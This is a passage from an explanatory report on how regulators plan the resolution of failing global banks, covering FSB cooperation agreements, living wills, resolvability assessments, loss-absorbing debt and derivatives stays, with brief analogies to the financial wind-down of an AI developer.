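The FSB lists commitments that the agreement should contain. All parties promise to consult each other before taking crisis measures, to take part in simulation exercises and to keep contact lists up to date. The home authority promises to warn the others without undue delay if the bank gets into difficulty, and to try to avoid actions that would cause instability elsewhere in the group. Host authorities promise to give similar warnings about local operations and not to pre-empt the home authority,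 but they keep their right to act alone in exceptional cases.

An agreement should also identify practical obstacles in advance. For instance, it should describe how a host country would recognise a transfer of local assets to a bridge institution, and list contracts that the authorities cannot transfer with legal certainty, such as those governed by the law of a country where the bank has no office. Most groups had signed agreements by 2021, and some cooperated and exchanged information before theirs was ready.

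To plan, the authorities need information that would be damaging if it leaked. News that officials are preparing for a bank's failure could start a run. A bank's customer lists and contracts are also commercially sensitive, and many countries' secrecy laws forbid supervisors to pass such material abroad. The FSB therefore asks countries to create legal gateways, provisions that let an authority disclose non-public information to named recipients or for stated purposes.

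The guidance lets an authority share plans, assessments and even details of customers and trading partners if the recipient needs them for resolution work. The following terms apply:

- The recipient may use the information only for resolution and may show it only to staff who need it.
- It must get the express consent of the authority that supplied the information before passing it on.
- If a court or parliament demands the information, the recipient must promptly tell the supplier, unless the law forbids this, and take reasonable steps to resist.
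- Freedom of information laws should not apply to it.
- National law should provide penalties for leaks.

An authority should not refuse a request for information on grounds of confidentiality if the requesting authority has adequate protection for it. Particularly sensitive material may go only to top officials. The bank must also show that it can produce the essential information within a short time, for example 24 hours.

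### Countries outside the group

A bank may be a small part of its parent's business and still hold a large share of a small country's deposits. That country's authorities would probably not sit on the parent's crisis management group (CMG). When it consulted on this problem, the FSB (2014) explained that CMGs limit their membership so that they can work efficiently and make decisions. The final document, *Guidance on Cooperation and Information Sharing with Host Authorities* (2015), acknowledges a tension between efficiency and inclusiveness.

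According to Amanda De Oliveira of the campaign group New Rules for Global Finance, a host authority outside a bank's standing group of authorities first sends the home authority its assessment of how important the bank is locally. The home authority may make its own assessment, and the two try to settle any difference. If they cannot, the home authority should accept the host's view as long as it meets the FSB's criteria, which include the bank's local size and how easily others could replace it. The two can then cooperate through an enlarged group, a regional group or a bilateral arrangement.

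The British Bankers' Association objected that hosts would exaggerate the importance of their local operations, and that banks would face requests from too many authorities. De Oliveira (2015), in *Brief Analysis of FSB Guidance on Strengthening Cooperation and Information Sharing*, argued instead that hosts are best placed to judge local harm, and that a country should join the CMG once it has shown that the bank is important there. She also criticised the confidentiality test because it lets a home authority withhold information from a host whose laws do not meet it. Small developing countries may be least able to meet the test.

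Her objection is persuasive about information, since a country cannot prepare for a plan it has not seen. It is weaker about membership, because a group with dozens of countries would struggle to decide anything over a weekend. According to the FSB, the home authorities of at least five G-SIBs had made arrangements with outside hosts by 2021. After the bank failures of 2023, the FSB added a note on communicating with these hosts to its *Good Practices for Crisis Management Groups* (2026).

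The same problem could be worse with an AI developer. A country with no data centre or local staff could still have hospitals that rely on the developer's model. If membership were based on what was material to the company, that country would be excluded.

### Why authorities follow rules that do not bind them

Neither the Key Attributes nor most cooperation agreements have legal force. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), an association of banks and other financial firms, saw this as a serious gap from the start. In *Making Resolution Robust* (2012), the IIF praised the powers in the standard but complained that it only encouraged authorities to cooperate and had no clear way to oblige them to.

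In *Bank Resolution and the Structure of Global Banks*, Bolton and Oehmke (2019) also doubted that countries would sign a binding treaty soon. They cited Dirk Schoenmaker's observation that agreements between supervisors typically end with an article stating that the agreement is not legally binding. The European Union is an exception because its law can oblige one member state to respect measures taken in another.

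Authorities still have several reasons to comply, one of which is publicity. The FSB publishes a yearly list of G-SIBs, so everyone knows which banks should have a CMG, an agreement and a plan. Its annual resolution report shows which powers each member country has and lacks. The FSB also runs peer reviews, in which members examine each other's progress, and planned one for 2026 on public backstops, meaning temporary public lending to a firm in resolution when private funding is no longer available.

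This scrutiny is limited because countries assess their own powers for the annual report, and the people who prepared a bank's plan help to judge it. The original standard mentioned a Peer Review Council to which CMGs would report, but the FSB did not establish one. It chose a Resolvability Assessment Process instead, in which senior officials from each bank's CMG report on whether the bank could go through resolution.

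A government that wants its banks to expand abroad also has an interest in adopting a resolution regime that other countries accept. If a host country distrusts the home country's arrangements, it can refuse to let a foreign bank open a branch, or insist on a separately capitalised subsidiary.

The authorities also deal with each other repeatedly, sometimes as the home authority and sometimes as a host. The Bank of England is the home authority for HSBC and a host authority for the big American banks. If it seized an American bank's assets in London without good reason, it could expect less help from the United States when a British bank failed.

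These pressures probably work best on what others can observe in normal times, such as laws, plans and meetings. They are weaker on the weekend when a bank fails, because an authority may then have to choose between its reputation abroad and large losses at home. How much cooperation a plan needs then depends on where in the group the authorities intervene.

### One point of entry or several

The FSB (2013) describes two basic strategies for resolving an international group. One is single point of entry, in which one authority, usually the home authority, acts only on the parent company while the subsidiaries keep operating. Losses in the subsidiaries pass up to the parent, whose shareholders and creditors bear them. The restructured parent then sends capital and cash to the subsidiaries that need them. A depositor at a foreign subsidiary should notice little, because the subsidiary never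 enters resolution.

In a multiple point of entry resolution, two or more authorities each resolve a different part of the group. The group breaks up along national, regional or business lines, and each part relies on its own capital. Some plans combine elements of both strategies.

A single point of entry avoids a tangle of separate proceedings like Lehman's, but the authorities have to trust each other. Host authorities must believe the parent will send money to their subsidiaries, and they must let money leave when a subsidiary elsewhere needs it. With multiple points of entry, each country depends mainly on resources it already controls. However, the bank must hold more capital, and its parts must be able to operate separately.

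### Why a single resolution is more efficient

Bolton and Oehmke modeled this choice mathematically, using a bank with subsidiaries in two countries. Each subsidiary owes money to short-term creditors, who will withdraw it if they might not be repaid. Shareholders and long-term creditors supply the loss-absorbing capital. In a bad year both subsidiaries earn little, but one also receives an additional sum. Nobody knows beforehand which one, so the bank as a whole can count on the sum but neither country can.

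A simplified example with invented figures shows why sharing helps. In a bad year each subsidiary has 20 in cash, and one of them receives another 20. Each subsidiary's future business is worth 60 if the group stays together but only 45 if the group splits, because the subsidiaries share computer systems and cash management.

If one authority resolves the whole group, it can divide the additional 20 equally. Each subsidiary can then safely owe its short-term creditors 90, made up of 20 in cash, 10 from the shared sum and 60 in future business. If two authorities act separately, each subsidiary must assume that the group will split and that it will not receive the additional sum, so it can safely owe only 65. A subsidiary that needs 100 in funding must therefore raise 10 in loss-absorbing capital under a single resolution and 35 under separate ones.

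A bank can reduce the cost of a split by building separate systems in advance, but it pays for these systems even if it never fails.

### How national incentives can defeat it

Bolton and Oehmke show that this efficient arrangement can fail before any crisis, when countries decide whether to join. Suppose the subsidiary in country A is nine times as likely to receive the additional sum as the one in country B. In a bad year, A has a 90% chance of paying 10 and a 10% chance of receiving 10, so its expected net payment is 8. A's regulator will agree to a single resolution only if the benefits to A are worth more than 8, and otherwise it will set up a national scheme. If both subsidiaries are equally likely to receive the sum, the expected payments cancel out and neither regulator has this reason to refuse.

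The arrangement can also fail during the crisis, even if both countries agreed to it. If the bad year arrives and the additional 20 is in the host country, the plan requires the host authority to release 10 to the subsidiary abroad. If it refuses, it keeps the money but the group splits. The table shows the host's cash plus the value of its subsidiary's future business in three situations.

| Situation | Host releases the money | Host keeps the money | Better for the host |
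|---|---|---|---|
| Shared systems, transfer of 10 | 40 − 10 + 60 = 90 | 40 + 45 = 85 | Release |
| Separate systems, transfer of 10 | 40 − 10 + 60 = 90 | 40 + 55 = 95 | Keep |
| Shared systems, transfer of 20 | 60 − 20 + 60 = 100 | 60 + 45 = 105 | Keep |

The host cooperates only when the transfer is smaller than its own loss from breaking up the group. With shared systems, it would lose 15 from a split, so it prefers to give up 10. With separate systems, it would lose only 5, so it keeps the money. In the last situation, the additional sum is 40 and the host must release 20, which is more than the 15 it would lose from a split, so it refuses.

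Refusing the transfer can harm the foreign country far more than it benefits the host. With separate systems, the foreign subsidiary would have 20 in cash and a business worth 55, but it owes 90. Its creditors run, and a hurried sale of the business might raise 30. That leaves the foreign country with 50, which is 40 less than it would have had with the transfer, while the host gains 5.

The model's results hold even if regulators care about losses abroad, as long as they value them somewhat less than losses at home. The model probably understates cooperation between large financial centres, because it covers a single failure and so leaves out the reputation that an authority might lose in later dealings. It may also overstate cooperation, because it assumes the host knows exactly how much the foreign subsidiary needs. In a real crisis the first transfer may not be enough, which gives a host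 more reason to hold on to its cash.

Bolton and Oehmke conclude that the best strategy depends on the bank. A single resolution fits a bank with closely shared operations and modest transfers between countries, while separate resolutions are more reliable for a decentralised bank that would need large transfers. A mixed approach assigns some loss-absorbing capital to each country in advance, so that the remaining transfer is small enough for the host countries to allow. The strategy also matters before a crisis, because local managers may work less hard to earn money that an authority could send to another country.

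The finding about shared systems could apply to the financial wind-down of an AI developer. A host authority would gain little by seizing a local data centre if the model could not run without engineers and access controls in California. It would have more reason to do so if the data centre held a complete copy of the weights and local staff could run the model themselves.

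## 2011 to 2026: living wills and whether they changed the banks

A living will, formally a resolution plan, describes how a firm could fail in an orderly way. A rule that the Federal Reserve and the FDIC adopted in 2011 requires large banks in the United States to write their own. In Britain and the European Union, the resolution authority writes the plan, and the bank must show that it could carry out its part.

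### Bankruptcy first, receivership as a fallback

Title I of the Dodd-Frank Act requires a large bank's resolution plan to work under ordinary bankruptcy law, which is poorly suited to banks. The biggest American banks get around this problem with a "single point of entry" strategy, in which only the parent company files for bankruptcy.

The fallback is Title II, under which the FDIC runs a receivership like the one it sketched for Lehman. The boards of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC must each recommend the receivership by a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury Secretary must agree after consulting the President. If the FDIC borrows from the Treasury, large financial firms must repay whatever the failed firm's assets do not cover.

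The FDIC resolves the insured bank inside a group under an older law, not under either title. It therefore introduced a separate planning rule for large insured banks in 2012, as the law firm Freshfields explains. A big American group may have to file both kinds of plan.

### Inside one bank's plan

Every Title I plan has a confidential part and a public summary, according to the Federal Reserve (2025). JPMorganChase is the largest bank in the United States, and the public summary of its *2025 Targeted Submission* (2025) runs to more than 100 pages.

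The bank first identifies its critical operations, the activities whose failure would threaten American financial stability. Regulators used to choose these, but the bank now applies its own method. It separately names 18 core business lines, which matter to its own revenue, profit or value. It then lists the 19 companies and foreign branches that these activities depend on most:

- the parent company and an intermediate holding company below it
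- the main bank and its branches in Hong Kong, London, the Philippines, Singapore, Sydney and Tokyo
- an American broker-dealer, a British investment bank, a European bank and a Japanese broker-dealer
- four asset management companies
- a company that processes payments for merchants
- a service company in India

The Indian company provides data processing, computer support and call centres only to the rest of the group. Fees from the other companies cover its costs, and it holds enough cash and liquid assets for about six months of expenses. The main bank owns most of the group's technology. Both companies should keep operating if the parent fails, whereas at Lehman the company that owned key systems sold them within a week.

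Important suppliers have agreed not to end their contracts just because the parent is bankrupt, and to let the bank transfer the contracts to a buyer. Internal controls stop staff from signing new supplier contracts without these terms. An AI developer could seek the same terms from the companies that rent it computing power, although it would still need money to pay them.

### How much cash a failure would take

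The plan estimates the cash that each subsidiary would need after the parent's bankruptcy:

cash needed = minimum for daily operations + highest cumulative net outflow

Suppose a subsidiary needs 10 at all times to operate. It loses 20 in the first week after the failure, 25 in the second and 5 in the third, and then receives 15 in the fourth. Its cumulative outflow peaks at 50 in the third week, so it needs 60. If it has only 45 of its own, the group must find another 15.

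That money would come from a central reserve at the intermediate holding company. When failure is imminent, a contract obliges the parent to transfer nearly all its remaining assets to this company, which must then support any subsidiary that runs short. The intermediate company has no outside creditors, so few people should have legal grounds to challenge the payments.

The parent has to file for bankruptcy while the group can still meet all these needs. The bank therefore monitors its capital and cash against triggers that move it through six stages, from normal business to a "resolution weekend" and its aftermath. Playbooks list the decisions directors and managers must take at each trigger.

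The forecasts assume that the bank deteriorates in less than 30 days, loses its investment-grade credit rating and cannot borrow without collateral. They also assume that it receives no extraordinary government support and that host authorities impose a mild form of ring-fencing, restricting transfers to the rest of the group. The bank has worked with local lawyers to list the approvals it would need from each important host country, the people to contact and the likely obstacles.

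### From the weekend to a smaller bank

On the resolution weekend, the parent's board would vote on bankruptcy and its lawyers would file court papers that the bank has already drafted. The lawyers would ask the judge to let a new, debt-free company take over the subsidiaries. A trust would own this company for the benefit of the parent's creditors. If the plan worked, nearly 5,000 branches would open as usual.

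The lawyers would ask for a ruling within 48 hours of the filing or by 5 p.m. on the next business day, whichever was later. This is one of the plan's more fragile steps because a judge would have about two days to approve the restructuring of the country's largest bank over creditors' objections. The bank has prepared due process arguments and an alternative request in case the judge refuses the transfer.

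Afterwards the group would shrink. The bank has identified 21 businesses that it could sell or float on the stock market, and it keeps a list of possible buyers and a playbook for each. It regularly tests whether it can fill an electronic data room with the information a buyer would want. The plan assumes the bank would sell five of these businesses and wind down most of its trading in shares and bonds. Closing nearly all the significant derivatives positions would take 24 months.

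The bank estimates that assets would fall by about 45% at its main bank and by more than 85% on average at its American, British and Japanese trading companies. The cash forecasts do not rely on proceeds from sales, which is sensible because buyers may be scarce in a crisis.

### Grades and sanctions

The Federal Reserve and the FDIC both review the Title I plans. They call a weakness a shortcoming if it raises questions about whether a plan is feasible, and a deficiency if it could undermine the plan. If both agencies find a deficiency, they declare the plan "not credible", and the following steps become available:

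1. The bank must submit a corrected plan by a deadline.
2. If the new plan is late or inadequate, the agencies can impose stricter capital, leverage or liquidity requirements, or restrict the bank's growth, activities or operations.
3. If the bank still has no acceptable plan two years after that, they can order it to sell assets or businesses. They must first consult the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of federal regulators.

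The agencies must act jointly at every step, so a disagreement between them protects the bank.

| Date of result | Plans reviewed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 11 American and foreign banks | The FDIC found all 11 not credible; the Federal Reserve did not join the finding |
| April 2016 | 8 American G-SIBs | Both agencies found five not credible; one agency alone objected to each of two others |
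| December 2016 | Corrected plans from the five | Four passed; Wells Fargo failed |
| June 2024 | 8 American G-SIBs | Shortcomings at four |
| May 2026 | The same 8, and 56 foreign banks | No shortcomings |

In 2014 the FDIC objected to unrealistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and regulators would behave in a crisis. It also said the banks had failed to make, or even identify, the changes that an orderly failure would require. The Federal Reserve avoided the words "not credible", but it joined the FDIC in telling the banks to simplify their legal structures, secure their shared services and produce reliable information faster.

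In April 2016, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve both rejected the living wills of Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorganChase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Only the FDIC rejected Goldman Sachs's plan and only the Federal Reserve rejected Morgan Stanley's, so neither bank faced the formal process. Citigroup's was the only plan that neither agency found "not credible".

Wells Fargo then became the first bank to reach the second step. It had corrected one of its three deficiencies but not the other two, which concerned shared services and how it organised its legal entities. In December 2016 the agencies barred it from creating international banking entities or buying non-bank subsidiaries. They also threatened to cap the size of its non-bank business if it did not correct the plan by the end of March. It submitted a new plan, and they lifted the restrictions in April 2017. The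 agencies have never used the power to force a sale.

In 2024, regulators found shortcomings in how Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorganChase planned to unwind their derivatives. The FDIC considered Citigroup's weakness a deficiency, which is a more serious grade, but the Federal Reserve did not, so it was graded a shortcoming. JPMorganChase could not update its forecasts quickly enough when market conditions changed. Its 2025 plan describes faster models and a new ability to estimate the effect of closing its derivatives one trading partner at a time.

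The results for 2025 were better. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters for certain domestic and foreign banking* (2026) reports no shortcomings in the plans of the eight American G-SIBs or the 56 foreign banks. These grades show that banks responded to criticism, but the agencies graded only the plans, which no American G-SIB has had to carry out.

### Tests in Britain and the European Union

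The Bank of England chooses the strategy for each bank and writes the plan. The bank must then remove anything that would prevent the plan from working. It assesses itself against three outcomes: it must have adequate financial resources, be able to continue business while it restructures, and be able to coordinate and communicate with the authorities and markets. The Bank of England publishes its own findings on each major bank by name.

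The Bank of England's first assessment, in 2022, relied largely on documents, according to Smith in *Testing times require time for testing*. The accountancy body ICAEW reports that it found shortcomings at three banks and areas for further enhancement at six, while one had no material issues. The second assessment, *Resolvability assessment of major UK banks* (2024), added practical tests for all eight major banks.

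In one test, held on two dates in late 2023, the Bank of England gave each bank 24 hours to forecast its cash needs over 180 days for an imaginary failure. The failure happened on day 90 in the first exercise and on day 65 in the second, so the bank had to rework its figures. In another test, each bank had three business days to assemble the documents an independent valuer would need to start estimating its losses.

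The Bank of England found only one shortcoming this time, in Standard Chartered's ability to carry out restructuring plans, according to Wise (2024). Five banks had areas for further enhancement. The quality and accuracy of the banks' data still varied substantially, but the Bank considered none of the problems likely to prevent a resolution.

It did not give pass or fail marks, because it sees readiness for resolution as a matter of degree. It checked whether the banks could measure and manage their capital and cash, but not whether they had enough. For international groups, it assumed that authorities would cooperate as intended. The tests therefore provide little evidence about such cooperation, the lack of which made Lehman's failure so disorderly across borders.

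The third assessment, in 2026–27, focuses on continuity and restructuring. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes letter to CFOs on firms’ preparations for the third Resolvability* (2026) explains that the tests should resemble how the Bank of England would work with a bank in real contingency planning and reflect the lessons of 2023.

The EU's Single Resolution Board (SRB) has a similar role for large banks in the banking union, which consists mainly of the euro countries. It writes their plans and can require a bank to change its structure or sell assets if the bank does not remove a serious obstacle to resolution. It first set out the capabilities that banks should build, then began testing them.

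According to the FSB, the SRB issued guidance in 2025 under which banks now report on their own readiness in a standard format, so that the SRB can compare them. Banks also need a testing programme and a way to follow up on the results. To speed up valuation, they should keep a permanent, regularly updated store of the data a valuer would use.

According to A&O Shearman's *SRB resolvability assessment of banking union banks in 2025* (2026), most banks were close to meeting the SRB's expectations. The remaining gaps were mainly in valuation, communication and the ability to separate parts of the business for sale. A testing framework for 2026 to 2028 is meant to show whether these capabilities work in practice.

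### Did planning change the banks?

The clearest structural change at JPMorganChase is the intermediate holding company it set up in connection with the corrected plan it filed in 2016. The bank moved most of its subsidiaries and a central reserve into this company, which had no outside creditors. A bank had little reason to do this in normal times, so pressure from regulators is the most likely explanation.

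The evidence on the number of legal entities is weaker. JPMorganChase reports a significant decrease in its core legal entities and says it reviews, at least once every two years, every company it intends to keep. It applies the same criteria to companies it acquires, including those that came with First Republic, a failed bank it bought in 2023. But this is the bank's own account, and it might have eliminated some entities even without living wills. *Resolution Planning Faces Regulatory Uncertainty*, by the consultancy Patomak Global Partners, notes that a simpler structure can reduce capital and operating costs.

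The number of companies in a group is also a poor measure of how easily the group could be wound down. Closing a hundred empty companies removes few obstacles, while one service company with six months of cash could keep the whole group running. The plans seem to have made real progress in removing such obstacles since 2008.

Banks can also produce information faster. JPMorganChase can forecast daily cash flows for up to 365 days, and the British banks produced theirs within 24 hours. LBIE's administrators, by contrast, had to correct its books before they could establish who owned what. Patomak adds that better data helps with almost all of a bank's daily work, which gives banks a reason to maintain it.

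Living wills did not make the largest banks smaller. JPMorganChase's total assets grew from about $2.3 trillion at the end of 2011 to about $4 trillion at the end of 2024. The agencies used the threat of sanctions to make banks easier to take apart, and relied on other rules to address their size.

### The criticisms and the regulators' replies

Some critics regard living wills as a paper exercise. Jonathan Gould, who as Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks and sits on the FDIC's board, questioned in January 2026 whether the plans were useful enough to justify the resources they require. According to Patomak's summary of his views, he also objected on legal grounds that regulators had enforced non-binding guidance as if it were law, and that the separate plans for insured banks gave the FDIC a "backdoor" influence over their everyday business. In May he abstained from the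 vote to release the feedback letters, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026).

The Bank of England replies that banks have to practise. Smith describes growing use of fire drills and simulations, and says exercises between authorities helped the Bank manage the events of March 2023. Practice answers the complaint about paper plans better than the complaint about cost, because exercises also take staff time.

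Confidentiality is another problem. Investors, customers and smaller host countries see only the summary that regulators require for transparency, so they cannot check the detailed assumptions behind a bank's claim that it could fail safely. Regulators say the full plans contain commercially sensitive information. Britain's published findings on each bank are a useful compromise, because outsiders at least learn where an independent authority found weaknesses.

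A plan may also prepare a bank for the wrong crisis. JPMorganChase's plan allows up to 30 days for the final decline, but Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) collapsed within two days. Even a forecast produced within 24 hours would have come too late for the run on SVB's British subsidiary. The American plans went largely unused in the bank failures of 2023.

JPMorganChase has since assumed larger withdrawals, with the heaviest in the first few days. Smith argues more broadly that no two failures are alike, so authorities should prepare several strategies, as the Bank of England did for that subsidiary. This makes the data and working relationships more valuable than the scenario in the plan.

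### The American loosening of 2025 and 2026

The FDIC now accepts much of the criticism of its separate plans for insured banks. In April 2025 it stopped asking for content it considered speculative or of low value, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FDIC updates IDI resolution planning for large banks* (2026), so as to reduce the burden on banks and focus on information that would help in an actual failure. Sanneh (2026) reports in *FDIC's Hill proposes fundamental resolution-planning reform* that the agency's chairman, Travis Hill, wanted quick access to critical operating data instead of long narratives written by banks.

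On 25 June 2026, the FDIC proposed to make the changes permanent and go further. The proposal would raise the filing threshold from $50 billion to $100 billion in assets (Roland, 2026, *US FDIC proposes easing of bank resolution plan requirements*). It would also cut the required information by more than half and lengthen the time between submissions (Seay, 2026). A companion proposal would lower deposit insurance premiums for large banks that opted in to measures to better prepare them for resolution.

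In the meantime, the FDIC has excused all insured banks from filing these plans in October 2026 and in 2027, according to the accounting firm KPMG. The shift towards usable data resembles the British and European approach, but authorities there also test whether banks can produce the data. If the FDIC receives shorter plans less often and does not test more, it may learn of a bank's weaknesses only when the bank fails. *FDIC relearns SVB lessons in resolution tinkering* (Bautzer, 2026) reports both support for the lighter requirements and lingering concerns.

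Britain has also narrowed its requirements. In March 2026 the PRA confirmed that it would raise the threshold at which banks must report on and publish their preparations from £50 billion to £100 billion in retail deposits, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA policy statement on amendments to resolution assessment threshold* (2026). The Bank of England does not expect to begin a fourth round of assessments before 2029–30.

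The proposed American changes do not affect the Title I plans, but how regulators grade those plans may matter as much as the rules. In September 2026 the agencies published feedback on the plans of 15 more large banks. Sanneh (2026) reports in *Fed & FDIC cite 'significant uncertainty' in Amex living will* that the agencies expressed "significant uncertainty" about whether American Express's plan was feasible. They did not find a formal deficiency, so the company faced none of the sanctions that had forced Wells Fargo to correct its plan.

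## 2014 to 2022: debt that absorbs losses and contracts that cannot be cut off

A living will that relies on a single point of entry can work over a weekend only if the bank prepares years in advance. The parent company must owe enough long-term debt that an authority can turn into shares, and the subsidiaries' trading partners must have no right to end their contracts just because the parent has failed. The FSB set a standard for the debt in 2015, and the largest banks began to rewrite the contracts in 2014 at their regulators' request.

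### How much a bank must hold

Total loss-absorbing capacity (TLAC) is the capital and long-term debt that a G-SIB must hold so that a bail-in can work. The minimum depends on two measures of the bank's size. Risk-weighted assets count each asset in proportion to its risk, so a safe government bond may count for nothing while a loan to a company counts in full. The leverage measure makes no such allowance for safe assets. A bank has to satisfy both minimums, which the FSB (2015) phased in as follows:

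| From | Share of risk-weighted assets | Share of the leverage measure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 16% | 6% |
| January 2022 | 18% | 6.75% |

Banks from emerging economies, in practice Chinese banks, had until 2025 to reach the lower level and until 2028 to reach the higher one.

The British rule shows where such figures come from. According to the FSB's *Review of the Technical Implementation of the Total Loss-Absorbing Capacity (TLAC) Standard* (2019), a British G-SIB must hold twice its ordinary capital requirement or 18%, whichever is higher. Half is meant to absorb the losses that made the bank fail, and the other half gives it enough new capital to reopen.

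Debt counts toward the minimum only if it will still be there when the bank fails. It must be unsecured, have at least a year left to run, and give its holders no right to demand early repayment. Tax bills, debts on derivatives and deposits that customers can withdraw on demand do not count. The FSB also expects debt to make up about a third of the minimum, because a bank that relied only on shareholders' equity might have little left by the time an authority stepped in.

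The FSB estimated that the standard would raise the average borrower's interest rate by about 0.02 to 0.03 percentage points. It put the yearly cost at no more than 0.03% of economic output and the benefit, from rarer and cheaper crises, at 0.15% or more. The benefit is much harder to check than the cost, because it depends on how well bail-in would work at a G-SIB, and no authority has yet tried it on one.

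### Why the parent company issues the debt

A resolution authority wants to impose losses on bondholders but not on depositors, suppliers and others the bank needs to stay open. This is difficult if all these creditors rank equally in law. Suppose bondholders and suppliers would each recover 60% of their money in a liquidation. If the authority wrote off the bonds completely and paid the suppliers in full, the bondholders would recover less than in liquidation and could claim compensation.

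A bank can avoid the problem by issuing the bonds from a holding company that does no banking itself. The holding company's main assets are its shares in the subsidiaries, and shareholders are paid after all other claimants. Even without a special law, a subsidiary's losses therefore reach the holding company's investors before they reach the subsidiary's own depositors and suppliers.

About two-thirds of G-SIBs issued their TLAC this way in 2019. Others, mostly in Europe, have a parent that is an operating bank. For these groups, the European Union created a class of bonds that ranks below a bank's other senior debts in insolvency.

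### A bail-in in numbers

A hypothetical bank has total assets of 1,500 and risk-weighted assets of 500. Its equity of 60 and bail-in debt of 55 give it TLAC of 115, which is 23% of risk-weighted assets and about 7.7% of total assets. According to JD Supra's *Resolution of G-SIBs*, capital needed for regulatory buffers does not count towards the 18% minimum. This bank could set aside 25 for buffers and still meet that minimum, which is 90.

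The bank then loses 50, and the authority converts all the bail-in debt into shares:

| | Before the loss | After the loss | After the bail-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | 1,500 | 1,450 | 1,450 |
| Deposits and other liabilities | 1,385 | 1,385 | 1,385 |
| Bail-in debt | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Equity | 60 | 10 | 65 |
| Equity as a share of risk-weighted assets | 12% | 2% | 13% |

The bank is now better capitalised than before the loss, and its depositors have lost nothing. The ratio is 13% only if risk-weighted assets stay at 500. If the same crisis made the remaining loans riskier and raised them to 600, the ratio would be about 11%.

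The former bondholders now own most or all of the bank. According to these accounts, the old shareholders still have a claim to 10 of the 65 in equity, or about 15%. But accounts drawn up over a weekend are provisional. If a closer valuation found another 10 of losses, the old shares would be worthless and the bondholders would own the whole bank, with equity of 55. They gave up 55 of debt, so they would still lose money if the stock market valued the bank at less than that. At half its book value, their shares would be worth 27.5.

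With a loss of 90 instead of 50, the bail-in would leave equity of only 25, or 5% of risk-weighted assets. The bank's assets would still cover its deposits, but depositors might not trust a bank with so little capital. A loss above 115 would reach the other creditors.

Countries carry out the conversion in two ways, which the FSB considers largely equivalent in economic terms. In an open-bank bail-in, the failed company itself issues new shares to its bondholders. In a closed-bank bail-in, a new company takes over the business and the old one goes into liquidation. The bondholders' claims stay with the old company, and the bondholders receive shares in the new one.

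### Debt placed in foreign subsidiaries in advance

A host authority may doubt that the parent's new capital will reach the local subsidiary. The FSB therefore requires the parent to commit part of the group's TLAC, called internal TLAC, to its most important foreign subsidiaries before any crisis.

The requirement applies to a subsidiary, or a set of subsidiaries in one host country, that accounts for more than 5% of the banking group's risk-weighted assets, operating income or leverage measure. The bank's crisis management group can add others that matter to the bank's critical functions. Each must hold between 75% and 90% of the TLAC it would need if it stood alone. The host authority sets the percentage after consulting the home authority.

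Suppose a subsidiary has risk-weighted assets of 100. Alone it would need TLAC of 18, and it must hold 75% of that, or 13.5. It has 8 in equity and borrows the other 5.5 from its parent, which raised the money from outside investors. The subsidiary then loses 6, which leaves equity of 2. The host authority cancels the 5.5 that the subsidiary owes its parent, and equity rises to 7.5. The parent now bears the loss, and the subsidiary has not entered resolution.

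The host authority normally needs the home authority's consent before cancelling the debt. A draft of the FSB's *Guiding Principles on the Internal Total Loss-absorbing Capacity of G-SIBs ('Internal TLAC')* (2016) suggested giving the home authority 48 hours to answer. In Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States, the host can cancel the debt if the home authority has not objected within 24 hours. If it does object, the host can still use its own resolution powers on the subsidiary.

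This arrangement gives a host authority good reason to trust the plan, because the authority can see the debt on the subsidiary's balance sheet and starts the process itself instead of waiting for a transfer from abroad. It therefore has less need to seize other assets when the group gets into trouble.

The drawback is that the group can no longer send this money wherever losses occur. For example, a bank might have TLAC of 90 and five foreign subsidiaries, each with risk-weighted assets of 100. One subsidiary suffers heavy losses and needs 30.

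| | Hosts require 75% | Hosts require 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in each subsidiary | 13.5 | 16.2 |
| Kept at the parent | 22.5 | 9 |
| Available to the subsidiary that needs 30 | 36 | 25.2 |

At 75%, the parent can cover the shortfall, but at 90% the subsidiary is 4.8 short even though the four healthy subsidiaries hold a total of 64.8.

The law firm Davis Polk (2017) thought losses were highly unlikely to match the distribution of internal TLAC, and warned that hosts' attempts to protect themselves could backfire. Banks wanted the FSB to say that hosts should stay near 75%, but the FSB left this out of the final principles, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm.

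Host authorities have set this figure differently. The FSB reported in its 2019 review that the EU had fixed it at 90% for foreign banks' subsidiaries and that the American rules worked out at about 89%. Hong Kong starts at 75% and can go higher if it doubts that the parent's spare resources would arrive. Britain decides case by case. Hong Kong's approach seems the most useful, because it gives a home authority a reason to make its promises believable, which a fixed 90% does not.

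GlobalCapital's *Years in the making, TLAC is still less than a plan* complained that the standard lacks detail where countries are most likely to disagree. The FSB's review partly supports this. The standard says that money kept at the parent should be "readily available" to any subsidiary, but in 2019 most countries had no rules on how to ensure this.

### Why derivatives escaped the usual freeze

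Lehman's trading partners could end their derivatives contracts at once because American law exempts these contracts from the usual bankruptcy freeze. Lawmakers allow this partly to protect firms such as an airline that has fixed its fuel price through a contract with a bank. If the bank fails and the law freezes the contract for months, the airline does not know whether it is still protected against rising prices. It might buy a second contract it does not need, or go without and lose more as prices rise. If it can end the contract at once, it knows its loss and can replace the protection. Lawmakers also feared that frozen contracts would spread one firm's failure to its trading partners.

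The right to terminate limits each partner's loss, but Financial Regulation International's *The ISDA 2015 Universal Resolution Stay Protocol* points out that using it can have disastrous consequences. Many derivatives contracts, like Lehman's, include a cross-default clause, which lets a trading partner terminate its contracts with a healthy subsidiary because the parent has failed. Under single point of entry, the authority's action against the parent would then trigger the collapse of the subsidiaries it was meant to protect.

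### A stay that works across borders

New resolution laws in the United States and the EU dealt with this problem at home by imposing a short stay on trading partners' right to terminate. If the authority restores the bank or moves the contracts to a sound company in that time, trading partners can no longer terminate because of the resolution. If it does neither, the right returns.

A foreign court might not respect the stay, however. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which publishes the standard contract for derivatives, gives an example (ISDA, 2015). A British bank's parent company enters resolution, and its American subsidiary has contracts with an American firm under New York law. British law suspends the firm's right to terminate the contracts, but a New York court might not apply British law, so the firm could terminate them anyway.

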